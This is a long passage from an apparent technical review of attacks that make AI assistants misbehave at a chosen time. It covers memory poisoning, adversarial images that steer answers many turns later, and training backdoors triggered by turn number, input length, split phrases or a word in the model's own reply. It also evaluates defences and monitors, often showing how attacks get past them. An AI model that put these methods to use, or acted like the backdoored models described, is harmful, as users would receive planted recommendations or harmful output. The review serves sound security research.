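When GPT-5.5 controlled its own memory, it saved 99.8% of the false memories meant to influence what the assistant says. In later conversations on a related topic, a separate model that selects memories retrieved 92% of them, and GPT-5.5 used 54% of those it received. Multiplying these rates gives an end-to-end rate of about 50%. Pulipaka and colleagues report end-to-end rates from 41.0% to 73.9% across six models.

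The rates for memories meant to influence an agent's actions show why the stages need to be measured separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 60% of the false memories it received on related topics, but it wrote only 6.5% of them in the first place. End-to-end rates for actions ranged from 3.0% to 66.0%.

A topic is a fairly selective trigger. When the later conversation was about something unrelated, the end-to-end rate was at most 1.0% for what assistants said and 5.0% for what agents did. Within a related conversation, attackers would have much less control over the timing and wording. The test conversations lasted three to six turns, and a judge model decided whether the assistant's behaviour reflected the memory. The attack would succeed if the assistant mentioned Tallow Hill at turn one or turn five, in any words.

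The researchers also took some attacks that had worked in the main experiment and tried them by hand on public chat websites. The false memory appeared in 24 of 25 cases on both ChatGPT and Claude. This confirms that such attacks can work on real products, but it doesn't show much about how often a new one would, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded.

### Can the software keep track of who wrote what?

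The obvious defense against these attacks is to record where each piece of text came from and accept instructions only from trusted sources. For example, a service can store the conversation history itself instead of accepting a copy from the program that sends the request. This prevents an outsider from replacing the history, but it doesn't help when the user submits a web page that contains a forged dialogue.

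The software can also mark such text as untrusted, but how well this works depends heavily on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues put documents between special markers and told the assistant not to form memories from them or from other external content. GPT-5.5 then wrote 1.8% of the false memories about what the assistant says, and 2.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to the defence. DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote 68.2%, and 56.4% under the adapted attack. Warnings refined by an optimisation program looked better at first, with Kimi-K2.6 writing 6.2%, but the adapted attack raised this to 64.6%.

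Leong found that a label alone can be useless. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini each sent the email to the attacker in all 50 runs, even when the software marked the recalled memory as not validated. An explicit rule against following stored email instructions stopped GPT-5.1 in every run but never stopped GPT-4.1-mini.

Chang and colleagues tried to defend the agent by marking tool output, warning it about planted instructions and repeating the user's request. On Qwen-3 and Grok-3, the forged dialogues still did better under these defences than the plain attacks did with no defence. Filtering out template tags would not fully solve the problem either. The attack still beat plain text on all three models tested when the researchers randomly changed 10% of the characters in the tags so that a simple filter would miss them.

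A filter for malicious content can only catch an attack in the text it checks. Leong tested two that examine the user's message, and neither could catch the forged memo, because it came from the document store. Two others checked the retrieved documents, but each missed the memo in all 360 of its runs. Three much stronger models recognised it all 50 times and raised no false alarms on ten harmless documents. But they saw the same memo every time, and Leong did not test them as part of a working agent. Detectors can also disrupt the user's task. In Chang and colleagues' tests, a single alarm removed the entire tool output, so the agent often couldn't finish.

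Checking changes to memory can catch planted text that other defences miss. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* reports results for a monitor that examines both incoming tool output and every proposed change to memory or skills. Across four models, this monitor cut the average attack success rate from 31.8% to 16.4%, compared with 19.8% for a monitor that examined only tool output. The two monitors used different models, so the difference may not come from checking the changes.

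Another option is to let the agent store anything but limit what it can read back. Leong removed the function that returns stored values, which reduced the attack's success to zero on eight of nine open models. Three other models found the forged memo again in the document store and sent the email in 13, 22 and 39 of 40 runs. A narrower method deleted any email address from recalled memories unless the user had mentioned it in the current message. This stopped the attack completely on three models, but Leong notes that an attacker could disguise the address, and the method does not cover the document store.

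Cleaning up afterwards also takes more than deleting one entry. In Leong's tests, four models saved the forged memo under several names in all or nearly all runs without a defence. One model stored the forwarding rule and the attacker's address separately, so deleting the rule would leave the address behind.

According to Leong, a system called MemLineage goes further and attaches a cryptographic record of origin to every memory. It stopped all attacks in a controlled test, but it's unclear how well it would work against an attacker who adapts to it. Such a record could be especially useful against a false preference for Tallow Hill flour, which contains no address or command for a filter to find and is wrong only because the user never said it. Software could block preferences that don't come from the user's own messages, but it would have to identify the source when it writes the memory.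 In some assistants, a separate program writes memories later by summarising the conversation, and by then the false preference may look like any other part of it.

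## Can an image shown at the start control an answer many turns later?

An altered image can affect a much later answer without containing any words that a filter could detect. Schlarmann and Hein's attack, visual memory injection, changes a photo too slightly for people to notice and takes effect only when the user raises the trigger topic, such as which stock to buy. The attacker optimises the image to make the model produce one particular sentence, whereas a false memory about a user's favourite flour does not fix the model's wording.

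### From a single answer to a conversation

Researchers already knew that small changes to an image could dictate a model's first answer. Schlarmann and Hein had shown this in 2023, and so had Bailey and colleagues in *Image Hijacks* (2024). The attacker takes a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, and looks for an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that makes the target string $y^*$ as likely as possible after a given message $u$:

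$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \sum_{l=1}^{m} \log p(y^*_l \mid u, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{l-1}, \tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $m$ is the number of tokens in the target string. The constraint limits the change in each pixel value to at most $\epsilon$. GCG uses essentially the same objective to choose a text suffix, but with pixels the attacker can follow the gradient directly.

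These single-turn attacks don't suit an attacker who can't control what the user asks. Schlarmann and Hein point out that some of the images make the model give the target string whatever the user asks, which soon arouses suspicion. Others work only if the user asks a specific question immediately after uploading the image. In 2024, Luo, Gu and colleagues studied how well such attacks carry over to different questions, but only within a single turn.

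In a longer conversation, the image stays near the start of the history, so the model can still attend to it at turn 27. Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, tested whether the attack depends on this. They hid the image from the model as soon as the trigger question arrived and left all the earlier text in place. The attack never succeeded. The model refused to give the recommendation and still answered the unrelated questions normally. So in the original attack, the model has to see the image when it answers, because the earlier responses don't carry the message forward.

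### Two terms and a changing history

Schlarmann and Hein add a second aim to the single-turn objective and vary what comes before the trigger. Let $u_1$ be the user's first question, $a_1$ a normal answer to it, $u^*$ the trigger question and $H_k$ the history before turn $k$. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \log p(a_1 \mid u_1, \tilde{x}) + \log p(y^* \mid H_k, u^*, \tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_\infty \le \frac{8}{255}.$$

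The term with $a_1$ rewards a normal first answer, which Schlarmann and Hein call benign anchoring. For a photo of a landmark, $u_1$ asks where the place is and $a_1$ names it. For other photos, $u_1$ asks for a caption and $a_1$ is the caption the model gives the unaltered image. Without this term, the objective would not penalise an image that makes the model recommend GameStop whatever the user asks.

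The term with $y^*$ rewards the target string when the trigger question comes at turn $k$. If $k$ were fixed during the optimisation, the image might work only when the trigger comes at that turn. Instead, $k$ changes every five steps, running from 2 to 8 and then starting again, a technique called context-cycling. At $k = 2$, the history contains only the first exchange. Each increase adds an exchange about something unrelated, such as budgeting apps or a slow internet connection, so at $k = 8$ there are six of them between the first answer and the trigger. Each of the seven lengths gets about 286 of the 2,000 steps.

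Neither term covers the responses in between. During the optimisation these are fixed text from the model's normal answers, and the objective doesn't reward the model for giving such answers when it sees the altered image. The researchers therefore had to check afterwards whether the model behaved normally at those turns. The published conversations show that its behaviour isn't perfect. When a user who had uploaded a photo from Seville asked Qwen2.5-VL how to organise an email inbox, the model began by explaining that the picture couldn't do it. In another conversation about the same photo, the user asked for affordable holiday destinations in Europe and the model suggested Seville. The unaltered photo might have had a similar effect, and neither response counts as leakage, because neither contains a keyword from the target.

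### How Schlarmann and Hein tested the attack

They attacked three open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. For the two target answers that recommended GameStop stock and a party called the National Freedom Party, they used 20 photos of striking but little-known landmarks, which someone might upload to find out where they are. For the other two, which recommended a Motorola phone and the nonexistent "Apple iCar", they used 20 random images from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photos. The limit of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by about 3% of its full range. The images measured 224 by 224 pixels, the same size Fort used to estimate how much text an image could dictate.

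In the tests, the user asked up to 25 questions between the first answer and the trigger, so the trigger came as late as turn 27. The questions came from three scripts of 25, and the optimisation had used only the first six questions of one script. One of the two unused scripts follows a single conversation about planning a holiday. The model wrote all its responses afresh, but the user's questions stayed the same whatever the model said. In the holiday script, the user's third message asks to hear more about the Greek islands even if the model has just recommended Portugal, Croatia and Hungary. Real users would react to what they read, but the tests cover only three sequences of user messages, though with many different sets of responses.

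The scripts also contain a few questions close to the triggers, such as what to consider when buying a used car and how ranked-choice voting works. If the model had mentioned the iCar in answer to the used-car question, the conversation would have counted as a failure. The results therefore give some evidence that the trigger is narrower than the whole subject of cars, although Schlarmann and Hein don't report a separate leakage rate for such questions.

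### What the attack achieved

Schlarmann and Hein present the success rates only as graphs, so comparisons are more reliable than exact percentages. The attack sometimes succeeded for every combination of model and target, including the car that doesn't exist. It still worked with more than 10,000 tokens of conversation between the image and the trigger, and on the two scripts that the optimisation had not used. Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than the older Qwen2.5-VL.

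The paper calls LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 the least robust model on the holiday script, then contrasts this with the other two scripts, where it describes the model as usually the most susceptible. "Least robust" and "most susceptible" mean the same thing, so one of the descriptions is probably a mistake.

The attacker often gets the target string almost word for word but doesn't control the rest of the response. In both published stock conversations with Qwen3-VL, the model began with "You should buy GameStop (GME) stock immediately." It stopped there in one conversation, but in the other it added that the stock was volatile and that the user should consider consulting a financial advisor. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 left out "immediately" and added its own reasons, including a claim that it had bought some shares earlier that day. Such invented reasons can make the recommendation more persuasive, and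 the attacker doesn't have to write them. Qwen2.5-VL gave a long technical description of the Motorola phone, which was released after the model. Schlarmann and Hein verified that most of these details were false.

The model's answer can also differ from the target. At the end of one conversation, Qwen3-VL strongly recommends the "Apple iMac" as the user's new car and then explains that an iMac is a desktop computer. This response would fail the keyword test described earlier, which requires "Apple iCar".

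### Why does the single-turn method fail?

To find out what each part of the method contributes, Schlarmann and Hein compared four versions on Qwen3-VL with the stock target.

| Version | Rewards a normal first answer | Unrelated exchanges in the optimisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single target | No | None | Almost complete failure after the first turn |
| With anchoring | Yes | None | Better in very short conversations |
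| With anchoring and a fixed history | Yes | Always the same number | Much better at all lengths |
| Full method | Yes | Number varies | Best, especially after several turns |

The single-target version optimises the image for one question with nothing before it, so the target sentence becomes much less likely once other text separates the image from the question. It still produces the target in a small share of later turns. Its objective also doesn't penalise producing that sentence in other answers, and it had the worst leakage of the four versions. As a result of both problems, its combined success rate was very low.

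Anchoring mainly reduces leakage, while varying the history mainly helps the image control an answer many turns later. On the holiday script, the full method had the highest rate of target success at every conversation length and about as little leakage as the version with a fixed history. The share of conversations without leakage hardly changed as conversations got longer, so an image that leaks usually does so early. An attacker could therefore find most leaks with a few short test conversations, but would need a 27-turn conversation to check whether the trigger still works at turn 27.

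The attack had moderate success with 500 optimisation steps, and 2,000 steps improved it at almost every length. With 8,000 steps there was no consistent further gain, and success on the holiday script fell. Schlarmann and Hein interpret this as overfitting to the conversations used in the optimisation.

The attack also has to work when users don't word the trigger question exactly as the attacker did. Schlarmann and Hein tested three paraphrases of each first question and each trigger question, such as asking which company's shares to invest in instead of which stock to buy. Average success fell only slightly, so the question's meaning matters more than its wording, at least for short, direct requests for a recommendation. They didn't test indirect paraphrases, such as asking what to do with some savings.

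### Can the attack survive without the image?

Some systems remove old images from the history to save memory, and others replace a long conversation with a summary. The original attack fails if the image is no longer in the model's context when the trigger appears. Dobre and colleagues asked whether an attacker could prepare for this.

The attack relies on the KV cache. At each attention layer, a model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, and later tokens use these to draw information from earlier ones. The software stores the vectors in the cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. If the image was in the context while the model processed an unrelated question and answer, the stored vectors for that text may contain information from the image, even though the words don't.

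Dobre and colleagues kept the two terms of the objective but calculated the target term with the image hidden. The image can then raise the probability of the target string only by changing what the model stores for the text that follows the image. They attacked Qwen3-VL using the same 40 images, four targets and keyword rule as Schlarmann and Hein. With the image hidden from the trigger onwards, the attack succeeded in roughly 80% to 90% of cases for the stock and party targets, and 40% to 60% for the car and phone targets. The rates were similar when the image was visible only while the model answered the first question. The gap between the targets is hard to interpret because the stock and party targets always came with landmark photos and the others with COCO images.

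To check that the message was in the cache, they generated a conversation with the altered image, then recomputed the cache for the same text with the clean image. The model never gave the target. They also tried the reverse, pairing text from a conversation about the clean image with a cache computed from the altered one. Among the cases where the normal attack worked, this produced the target 57% of the time for images optimised to be hidden at the trigger, and 92% for those optimised to be hidden after the first answer. The text of the earlier responses was therefore not enough to make the attack work, and often wasn't necessary.

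This attack also survived some summaries. In one test, the model wrote a summary of the conversation, and from then on it could see only the system prompt, the summary and any later turns. The software kept the cache of the summary instead of processing its text again. The trigger produced the target in 89% of conversations if the model had seen the image until it finished the summary, and in 70% if it had seen the image only during the first answer. A summary that contained a target keyword counted as a failure, so the model recommended GameStop even though no text it could see mentioned the company. The rates fell to 64.4% and 56.8% when Dobre and colleagues also required a coherent recommendation, a fully coherent summary and no useless answer in between.

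The attack works on Gemma-4-12B, a 2026 model, as well as on Qwen3-VL. Images optimised for Gemma produced the stock or party target in more than 90% of conversations with up to three unrelated exchanges and in 73% of those with six, again with the image hidden at the trigger. The attack worked even though, in 40 of the model's 48 layers, each token can attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. After a long answer, those layers can't reach the image directly, even if it is still in the history.

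These results extend the original work but don't directly replicate it, because they come from a different objective and a harder test. They also show that the absence of keywords is a weak sign of normal behaviour. In the simplest version of the new attack, with the image hidden at the trigger, a judge model gave the unrelated answers in the phone conversations an average score of 0.46 out of 1. A revised version, which among other changes rewards answers close to those of the unattacked model, raised this to 0.92 with little change in success. When the model lost the image after the first answer, the same revision reduced success from 62% to 32% for the car and from 50% to 18% for the phone, and didn't consistently improve the answers.

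### How much does it help to choose the image?

Schlarmann and Hein argue that even a moderate success rate is dangerous because an attacker can discard the altered images that fail in testing. One successful image can reach many users, and the attacker can choose an attractive photo that people are likely to upload.

Dobre and colleagues measured how much this choice helps. They made three altered versions of each landmark photo for the stock target and tested them in conversations of up to 100 turns, with the image hidden at the trigger. In the longest conversations, the best version succeeded for 85% of the photos, while the average success rate over all versions was 42%. These images were optimised with up to 12 unrelated exchanges. For images optimised with up to six, as in the original attack, the rates were 50% and 23%. Training on longer conversations helped with or without selection,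 though those images also received more optimisation steps. Optimising with more than 12 exchanges brought no further improvement.

The 85% probably overstates what a real attacker would achieve. Dobre and colleagues chose the best version using the same conversations on which they reported results, while an attacker would have to choose before knowing what users will ask. The attacker would also have to test each image repeatedly, because Schlarmann and Hein's models sampled their responses and an image that works once may fail the next time.

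Schlarmann and Hein also allowed only one image per conversation. If the user uploads several, the model's attention is divided among them, and the altered image could have a weaker effect.

### What can an attacker do without the weights?

Both versions of the attack require white-box access, but not necessarily to the exact model that the victim uses. Schlarmann and Hein optimised images on Qwen3-VL and tried them unchanged on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from it, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. The images produced the stock recommendation about as often as on Qwen3-VL. A company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps its weights secret may therefore still be exposed. We can infer little from this result about models with no public relative, which include most of the leading commercial assistants. Schlarmann and Hein describe attacks on models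 available only through an interface as an open challenge.

Attackers with black-box access can also use images, but they get less control over the wording. In *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Das, Jawad and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is the user, who puts the harmful request in the image as readable text and sends three messages that lead the model towards carrying it out. Das and colleagues define the goal as a particular response at a particular turn, but in their experiments any response counts as a success if at least one of two judge models rates it 4 or 5 out of 5 for toxicity. At turn three, the attack succeeded 91.5% of the time on a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters and 77.3% on GPT-4o. These rates don't measure control over exact wording, and they provide little evidence of control over timing because some responses were already harmful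 at turn two.

*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) describes an attack on assistants that store a user's images and retrieve them in later conversations. The attacker alters an image so that public image encoders represent it like a quite different picture, and relies on the unknown encoder in the victim's assistant doing the same. After storing a photo of a healthy meal, the assistant could then retrieve a memory of a high-calorie one and give bad dietary advice. The assistant retrieved the altered entry and gave a response close in meaning to the attacker's concept 61.6% of the time when earlier text in the conversation described the real image, and 58.4% of the time when the image introduced a new subject. The attacker can choose the kind of meal in the false memory, but not the assistant's exact words or the turn at which the memory comes up, which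 depends on when a question retrieves it.

An attacker can also make small changes to audio input. The discussion page for Schlarmann and Hein's paper lists two related papers on audio, *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) and *SoundBreak* (2026). Benign anchoring and context-cycling don't require an image, so an attacker could in principle optimise a recording in the same way if the model keeps the sound in its history.

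## Can a model be trained to misbehave at a particular turn?

An attacker who tampers with a model's training can choose the turn number at which it misbehaves, whereas an altered image takes effect when a certain topic comes up, so the timing depends on the user's questions. Tampering with training creates a backdoor rather than a jailbreak in the narrow sense, because nobody has to trick the finished model with a special input. The attacker might be a contractor, a dishonest employee or the supplier of a software package that a company uses to adapt an open model. The attack requires far more access than a chat window provides, but no other known method controls the turn number as directly.

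### How a model learns to count turns

Lu and colleagues define the trigger with an activation function. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of turns that the attacker has chosen, then

$$g(t) = \mathbf{1}[t \in \mathcal{T}].$$

When $g(t) = 1$, the model should give the attacker's output. At all other turns, it should respond as a clean model would. The attacker's turns can be a single turn, every third turn, or all turns from some point onwards. The function $g$ does not depend on what the user writes.

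The model has to infer the turn number $t$ from the tags in the chat template. Before the ninth response, the tags mark nine user messages and eight finished responses. Training can link that pattern to an output, just as it links a question to an answer.

The tampered training code rewards the target output at the chosen turns and the original response at all other turns. To suppress leakage, it also penalises any probability that the model still gives to the target's tokens at those other turns. The code is also designed to spread the model's internal activity over more dimensions, so that later changes to the model are less likely to remove the backdoor.

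Lu and colleagues removed these aims one after another on Qwen3-4B. The model still produced the target at more than 99% of the chosen turns in every version. Without the penalty, the clean rate (the share of other turns without the target) fell to 97.44%. When they also stopped rewarding the original responses, the clean rate fell to 5.61%, and a model trained only to produce the target at the chosen turns produced it at every turn. Nearly all the difficulty therefore lies in keeping the target out of the rest of the conversation. If turns were independent, a clean rate of 97.44% would keep the target out of the first eight turns in only about 81% of conversations.

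### Normal for eight turns

The main experiment tested whether one fixed sentence would appear only from the ninth turn onwards, in conversations of 2 to 15 turns. The researchers made the longer conversations by joining ones from a public dataset. They used four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Qwen3, Mistral and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On average, the sentence appeared at 98.10% of target turns, with a range from 96.04% to 99.43%, and the clean rate was 99.96%. Even if every leak fell in a different conversation, leaks at 0.04% of turns would spoil only about 0.3% of eight-turn openings. An attacker who requires both the sentence and a clean opening would therefore succeed almost as often as one who requires only the sentence.

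For the ninth turn alone, a separate test on the DeepSeek model gave a success rate of between 96.9% and 98.6%.

Because the training conversations were joined together, the models might have learned to notice changes of subject instead of counting turns. Lu and colleagues tested the same models on two other dialogue datasets without further training, and the attack's success rate averaged 91.73%, with 88.52% for the weakest model. The backdoor therefore doesn't depend much on how they built the training conversations.

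The headline results leave some doubt about whether a model can be trained to misbehave at only a single turn. Switching to the target sentence after the eighth turn and never switching back is easier than having to return to normal at the tenth. The researchers also tested triggers that fire at every second, third or fourth turn, but the 98.10% result comes from the version that stays on.

A turn number also says nothing about the subject of the conversation. If the model answers "You should buy Tallow Hill flour" when the user's ninth message is about oven temperatures, the user will notice. Lu and colleagues offer two ways around this problem. In one version, the model shortens its answer to a single sentence from the ninth turn on. The answer stays relevant, but GPT-4 scored these responses 1.9 to 3.3 points lower out of 10 than those of the clean models. At other turns, the scores changed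 by at most 0.42 points. The other version requires both the right turn and a keyword in the user's message:

$$g(t, u_t) = \mathbf{1}[t \in \mathcal{T}]\, h(u_t),$$

where $h(u_t)$ equals 1 if the message contains the keyword. This worked at 95.64% to 98.71% of target turns. The keyword was a meaningless pair of letters, so the test doesn't show whether a natural topic such as flour would work as well.

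### Turn number or length?

Conversations get longer as they go on, so a backdoor that seems to depend on the number of turns might instead depend on the amount of text. Lu and colleagues tested the two separately and found that, at least on the DeepSeek model, the backdoor depends on the number of turns. With ninth-turn inputs averaging about 1,840, 2,980 or 3,880 tokens, the success rate stayed between 96.9% and 98.6%. With eighth-turn inputs of about 3,840 tokens, more than twice as long as the shortest ninth-turn inputs, 99.84% of the responses were clean.

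Input length can also trigger a backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) use the fact that a model encodes each token's position and so has information about the length of its input. Their attacker only adds examples to the training data, without changing the training code. The backdoor can activate above a certain number of tokens, within a range, or at one exact length. In their experiments, as few as 90 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor.

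A length trigger gives much looser control over the turn. With a threshold of 3,000 tokens, someone who pastes in whole recipes might set it off at turn two, while someone who asks short questions might not reach it until turn fifteen. Wen and colleagues recommend the exact version only for attackers who can write the input themselves. They also demonstrated a backdoor that an innocent user activates just by continuing to talk, which leads the model to make a tool call chosen by the attacker. They describe this as a proof of concept, not a reliable way to steal data.

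*Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) instead describes a backdoor that stays inactive for a period after someone uses an everyday word. The attacker can set the length of this delay but can't control when someone uses the word. After the delay, the attack succeeds about 99% of the time on four language-processing benchmarks.

### Which defences remove the turn trigger?

Lu and colleagues tested seven defences. The table shows how often the fixed sentence still appeared at the target turns.

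| Defence | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Mistral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.04% | 98.64% | 98.29% | 99.43% |
| Deleting unusual words (ONION) | 95.47% | 99.82% | 98.01% | 99.49% |
| Translating messages and back | 94.83% | 99.61% | 98.98% | 99.15% |
| Further fine-tuning | 96.28% | 95.32% | 70.64% | 97.00% |
| Pruning | 52.37% | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Quantisation | 97.89% | 89.21% | 98.57% | 87.21% |
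| Generic role names | 86.18% | 97.98% | 99.95% | 98.61% |
| New format for 60% of inputs | 39.14% | 39.21% | 39.82% | 46.32% |

The two defences that clean up the user's messages made almost no difference, because the messages contain nothing to remove. Fine-tuning helped only on Mistral. Pruning, which deletes less important weights, nearly halved the attack's success rate on Llama 2, the only one of the four models it supported. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 0.461 to 0.350. Quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision, lowered the success rate by 9 to 12 points on two models.

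Changing the role names to plain words such as "User" had little effect, since the remaining separators still show how many turns have passed. The last row looks like a defence that stops a little over half of the attacks, but that impression is wrong. The researchers rewrote 60% of the conversations in a format that the model doesn't normally use, with different tags, separators and message boundaries, and left the other 40% unchanged. On the rewritten conversations, the attack succeeded only 4.6% of the time. If it succeeded as often as before on the unchanged ones, the overall rate should be

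$$0.4 \times 98.10\% + 0.6 \times 4.6\% \approx 42.0\%,$$

and the average of the four measured rates is 41.1%. About 95% of the remaining successes therefore come from conversations that the defence never touched. The same arithmetic suggests that DeepSeek was the exception, with a success rate of roughly 11% on the rewritten conversations.

Rewriting every conversation reduced the attack's success rate to below 5%, but it also lowered the backdoored models' MMLU score by 45.9%. The clean models lost 47.4%, so the damage comes from the unfamiliar format, not the backdoor. A loss of that size would reduce the average score of the four backdoored models to about 0.32, which no company would accept, since guessing among four options gives 0.25. It might be better to put the whole earlier conversation into one user message in the model's usual format, so that every response looks like the first.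 The results make this plausible, but it would need its own test.

Running longer test conversations is a simpler way to find the basic version of the backdoor. A single conversation that reaches the ninth turn has about a 98% chance of producing the fixed sentence. Lu and colleagues point out that testers have limited budgets and that long conversations use them up, so the attacker benefits from choosing a later turn. The keyword version is much harder to find because the tester must both reach the right turn and guess the word.

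### Triggers split across turns

Other backdoors are triggered by what users say. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, split the trigger across two user messages, and the model is meant to misbehave only after both parts have appeared. The idea comes from secret sharing in cryptography, where a single share reveals nothing about the secret. The attacker adds training conversations that contain both parts and have a fixed refusal sentence as the second response. Other conversations contain only one part and keep the normal response, which trains the model to respond normally until both parts are present.

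The triggers were rare letter combinations, two first names placed before the messages, and strings found with a gradient-based search. On Mistral, both parts of the trigger together produced the refusal in 79% to nearly 100% of cases, and one part alone did so in at most 11%. On Llama 3, when 5% of the training conversations contained the rare letter combinations, the refusal appeared in 75% of cases with both parts, but also in about 38% with one part and 36% with none. Poisoning 20% of the conversations raised the rate with both parts to 99.7% and lowered the rate with none to about 4%. A response counted as the refusal if its similarity to the fixed sentence exceeded 0.65, so these rates show control over the message but not necessarily over the exact words.

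The backdoor depends partly on the position of the triggers, although the paper describes it as independent of position. On Mistral, the names and the optimised strings worked just as well in reverse order, while the rare letter combinations lost 11 to 29 points. Delaying the second trigger from turn two to turn three reduced success to between 12% and 76%, depending on the type of trigger and the amount of poisoned data. An attacker who wants the model to produce the sentence at turn four probably has to include such delays in the training examples.

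Tong and colleagues also propose a defence that changes how the model chooses its words. A language model refines its prediction layer by layer, and one can read off a provisional prediction before the last layer. The defence scores each possible next token $x$ by

$$\log p_{\text{final}}(x) - \log p_{\text{inter}}(x),$$

where $p_{\text{inter}}$ is the prediction of one of the last eight layers, the one that differs most from the final prediction. If that layer already favours the backdoor's sentence, the subtraction makes the sentence less likely. The correction is strongest for the first tokens and then fades quickly, on the assumption that a response that starts normally will continue normally.

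This reduced the success rate to between 0.35% and 31.5% on Mistral and between 2.9% and 19.1% on Llama 3, with a loss of quality in ordinary answers that the researchers consider slight. It did much better than ONION against the first names, which don't look unusual and still worked about half the time on Mistral after ONION's filtering. ONION did better against the rare letter combinations on Mistral, reducing the success rate to less than 2%, compared with 10% to 30% for the new defence. A third method, which looks for single words with a large influence on the model, had almost no effect, probably because neither part of the trigger has much influence alone.

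In *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, Hao, Yang and Lin (2024) used whole subjects as the two parts of the trigger. In one version, the user first asks a harmful question about robbery, which the model refuses, and then one about drugs, which it answers. In the other, a harmless conversation about banks comes before the question about robbery. An attack counted as successful only if the model responded safely to the first subject and harmfully to the second, so this test, unlike most, also checks the earlier turn. The two versions succeeded in 76% and 86% of cases on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and in 94% and 93% on Vicuna-7B. Models trained without the poisoned conversations gave the same pattern in 3% to 18% of cases.

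Hao and colleagues then fine-tuned the backdoored models on 20,000 clean examples, as a cautious company might, and the attack still succeeded 65% to 72% of the time. On the smaller model, the rate stayed above 50% even with twice as many clean examples or examples from a different source. The target was harmful content in any wording, so the study shows control over when the model stops refusing but not over what it then says.

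The two papers disagree about how model size affects vulnerability. Hao and colleagues expect larger models to be more vulnerable because Vicuna learned the backdoor better than the tiny model. Tong and colleagues suggest that smaller models learn it more easily, because Mistral (7 billion parameters) needed less poisoned data than Llama 3 (8 billion). The models in each comparison also differ in many other ways, so neither result isolates the effect of size.

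### A trigger in the model's own answer

In all the attacks with split triggers, the user's messages contain both parts. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, moved the trigger into the model's own response. They trained models to comply with a harmful request if the previous response contained the word "dormant" and to refuse if it did not. The attacker first asks an innocent question that is likely to bring up the word. The user in our baking example might trigger this by accident, since a model explaining how to revive a neglected sourdough starter could easily call the yeast dormant. In three large collections of conversations, the word appeared in only one in 5,000 to one in 500 exchanges.

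The researchers taught the models this rule using pairs of conversations with the same questions and almost the same first answer, where only one conversation in each pair contained the word. In testing, the four models complied with the harmful request in 84% to 100% of cases when the word appeared and refused in 83% to 100% of cases when it did not.

These success rates leave out every conversation in which the model failed to say the word. In the main tests, the model said it in only 22% to 65% of conversations, because the researchers wanted enough conversations both with and without the word. Llama 2 with 5% poisoned data said the word in 60% of conversations, and the attack worked in 93.75% of those, so the whole sequence succeeded about 56% of the time. For Gemma, the attack worked every time the model said the word, but that happened in only about 22 of the 100 test conversations,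 so the 100% rate is based on few cases.

A real attacker could choose better questions. Zhang and colleagues picked five by hand and asked each one 40 times, and every model said the word every time. They therefore treat the conditional rate as the overall rate. This is reasonable when the attacker writes the messages, but the perfect result covers only the first turn, and the test questions asked for a one-sentence answer.

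Filters on the user's messages again did little on most models. The largest effects came from translating the messages into another language and back, which lowered the attack's success rate on the DeepSeek model from 96% to 74% in one setting, and from quantisation, which had a similar effect there. All the conversations had two turns, with the trigger word in the response immediately before the harmful request. It is not known whether the word would still work several turns later, which an attacker would need to know to choose the turn.

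The researchers also examined a direction in Llama 2's activations that earlier work had linked to refusal. Replacing one ordinary word in the first response with "dormant" weakened this refusal signal in 95 of 100 otherwise identical conversations. The average signal fell only from 71.0 to 67.9, and the researchers did not test whether restoring it makes the model refuse again. The result fits their explanation of the attack but is not the direct proof they claim.

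### What happens after the trigger?

Most backdoor studies examine only the first response that the trigger affects. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, 2026) follows the conversation further, using models fine-tuned for psychological counselling. The attackers are two people who contribute training dialogues, one as the client and one as the counsellor. The trigger is a phrase that a client might use, "extremely desperate" in Chinese, and the attackers aim to steer the client towards medication. With 500 poisoned dialogues, the model recommended a named antidepressant in its next response in 82% to 92% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

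A second version spreads the attack over three responses. The first must comfort the client without proposing medication, the second must raise treatment without naming a drug, and the third must name one. If $z_k$ equals 1 when response $k$ meets its condition, success requires

$$z_1 z_2 z_3 = 1.$$

This is close to the rule for a target at a chosen turn, because naming the drug too early makes the whole attempt fail, but the turn is counted from the trigger instead of from the start of the conversation. The attack succeeded in 57% to 66% of cases, though Xia and colleagues note that this assumes the client's replies roughly follow the expected path. The method also worked in maths tutoring, where the model confirmed a student's wrong solution over three responses in 98.7% of 76 problems. Confirming the same mistake three times is probably easier than moving through three different stages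 in the right order.

In the last version, a simulated client replied freely for 15 turns after the trigger. The backdoored models steered towards professional help or medication in 75% to 93% of their responses. But a good counsellor might also suggest professional help to someone in despair, so the researchers gave clean models the same conversation histories. The clean models did the same in 43% to 67% of responses, so the difference due to the backdoor was between 8 and 50 percentage points.

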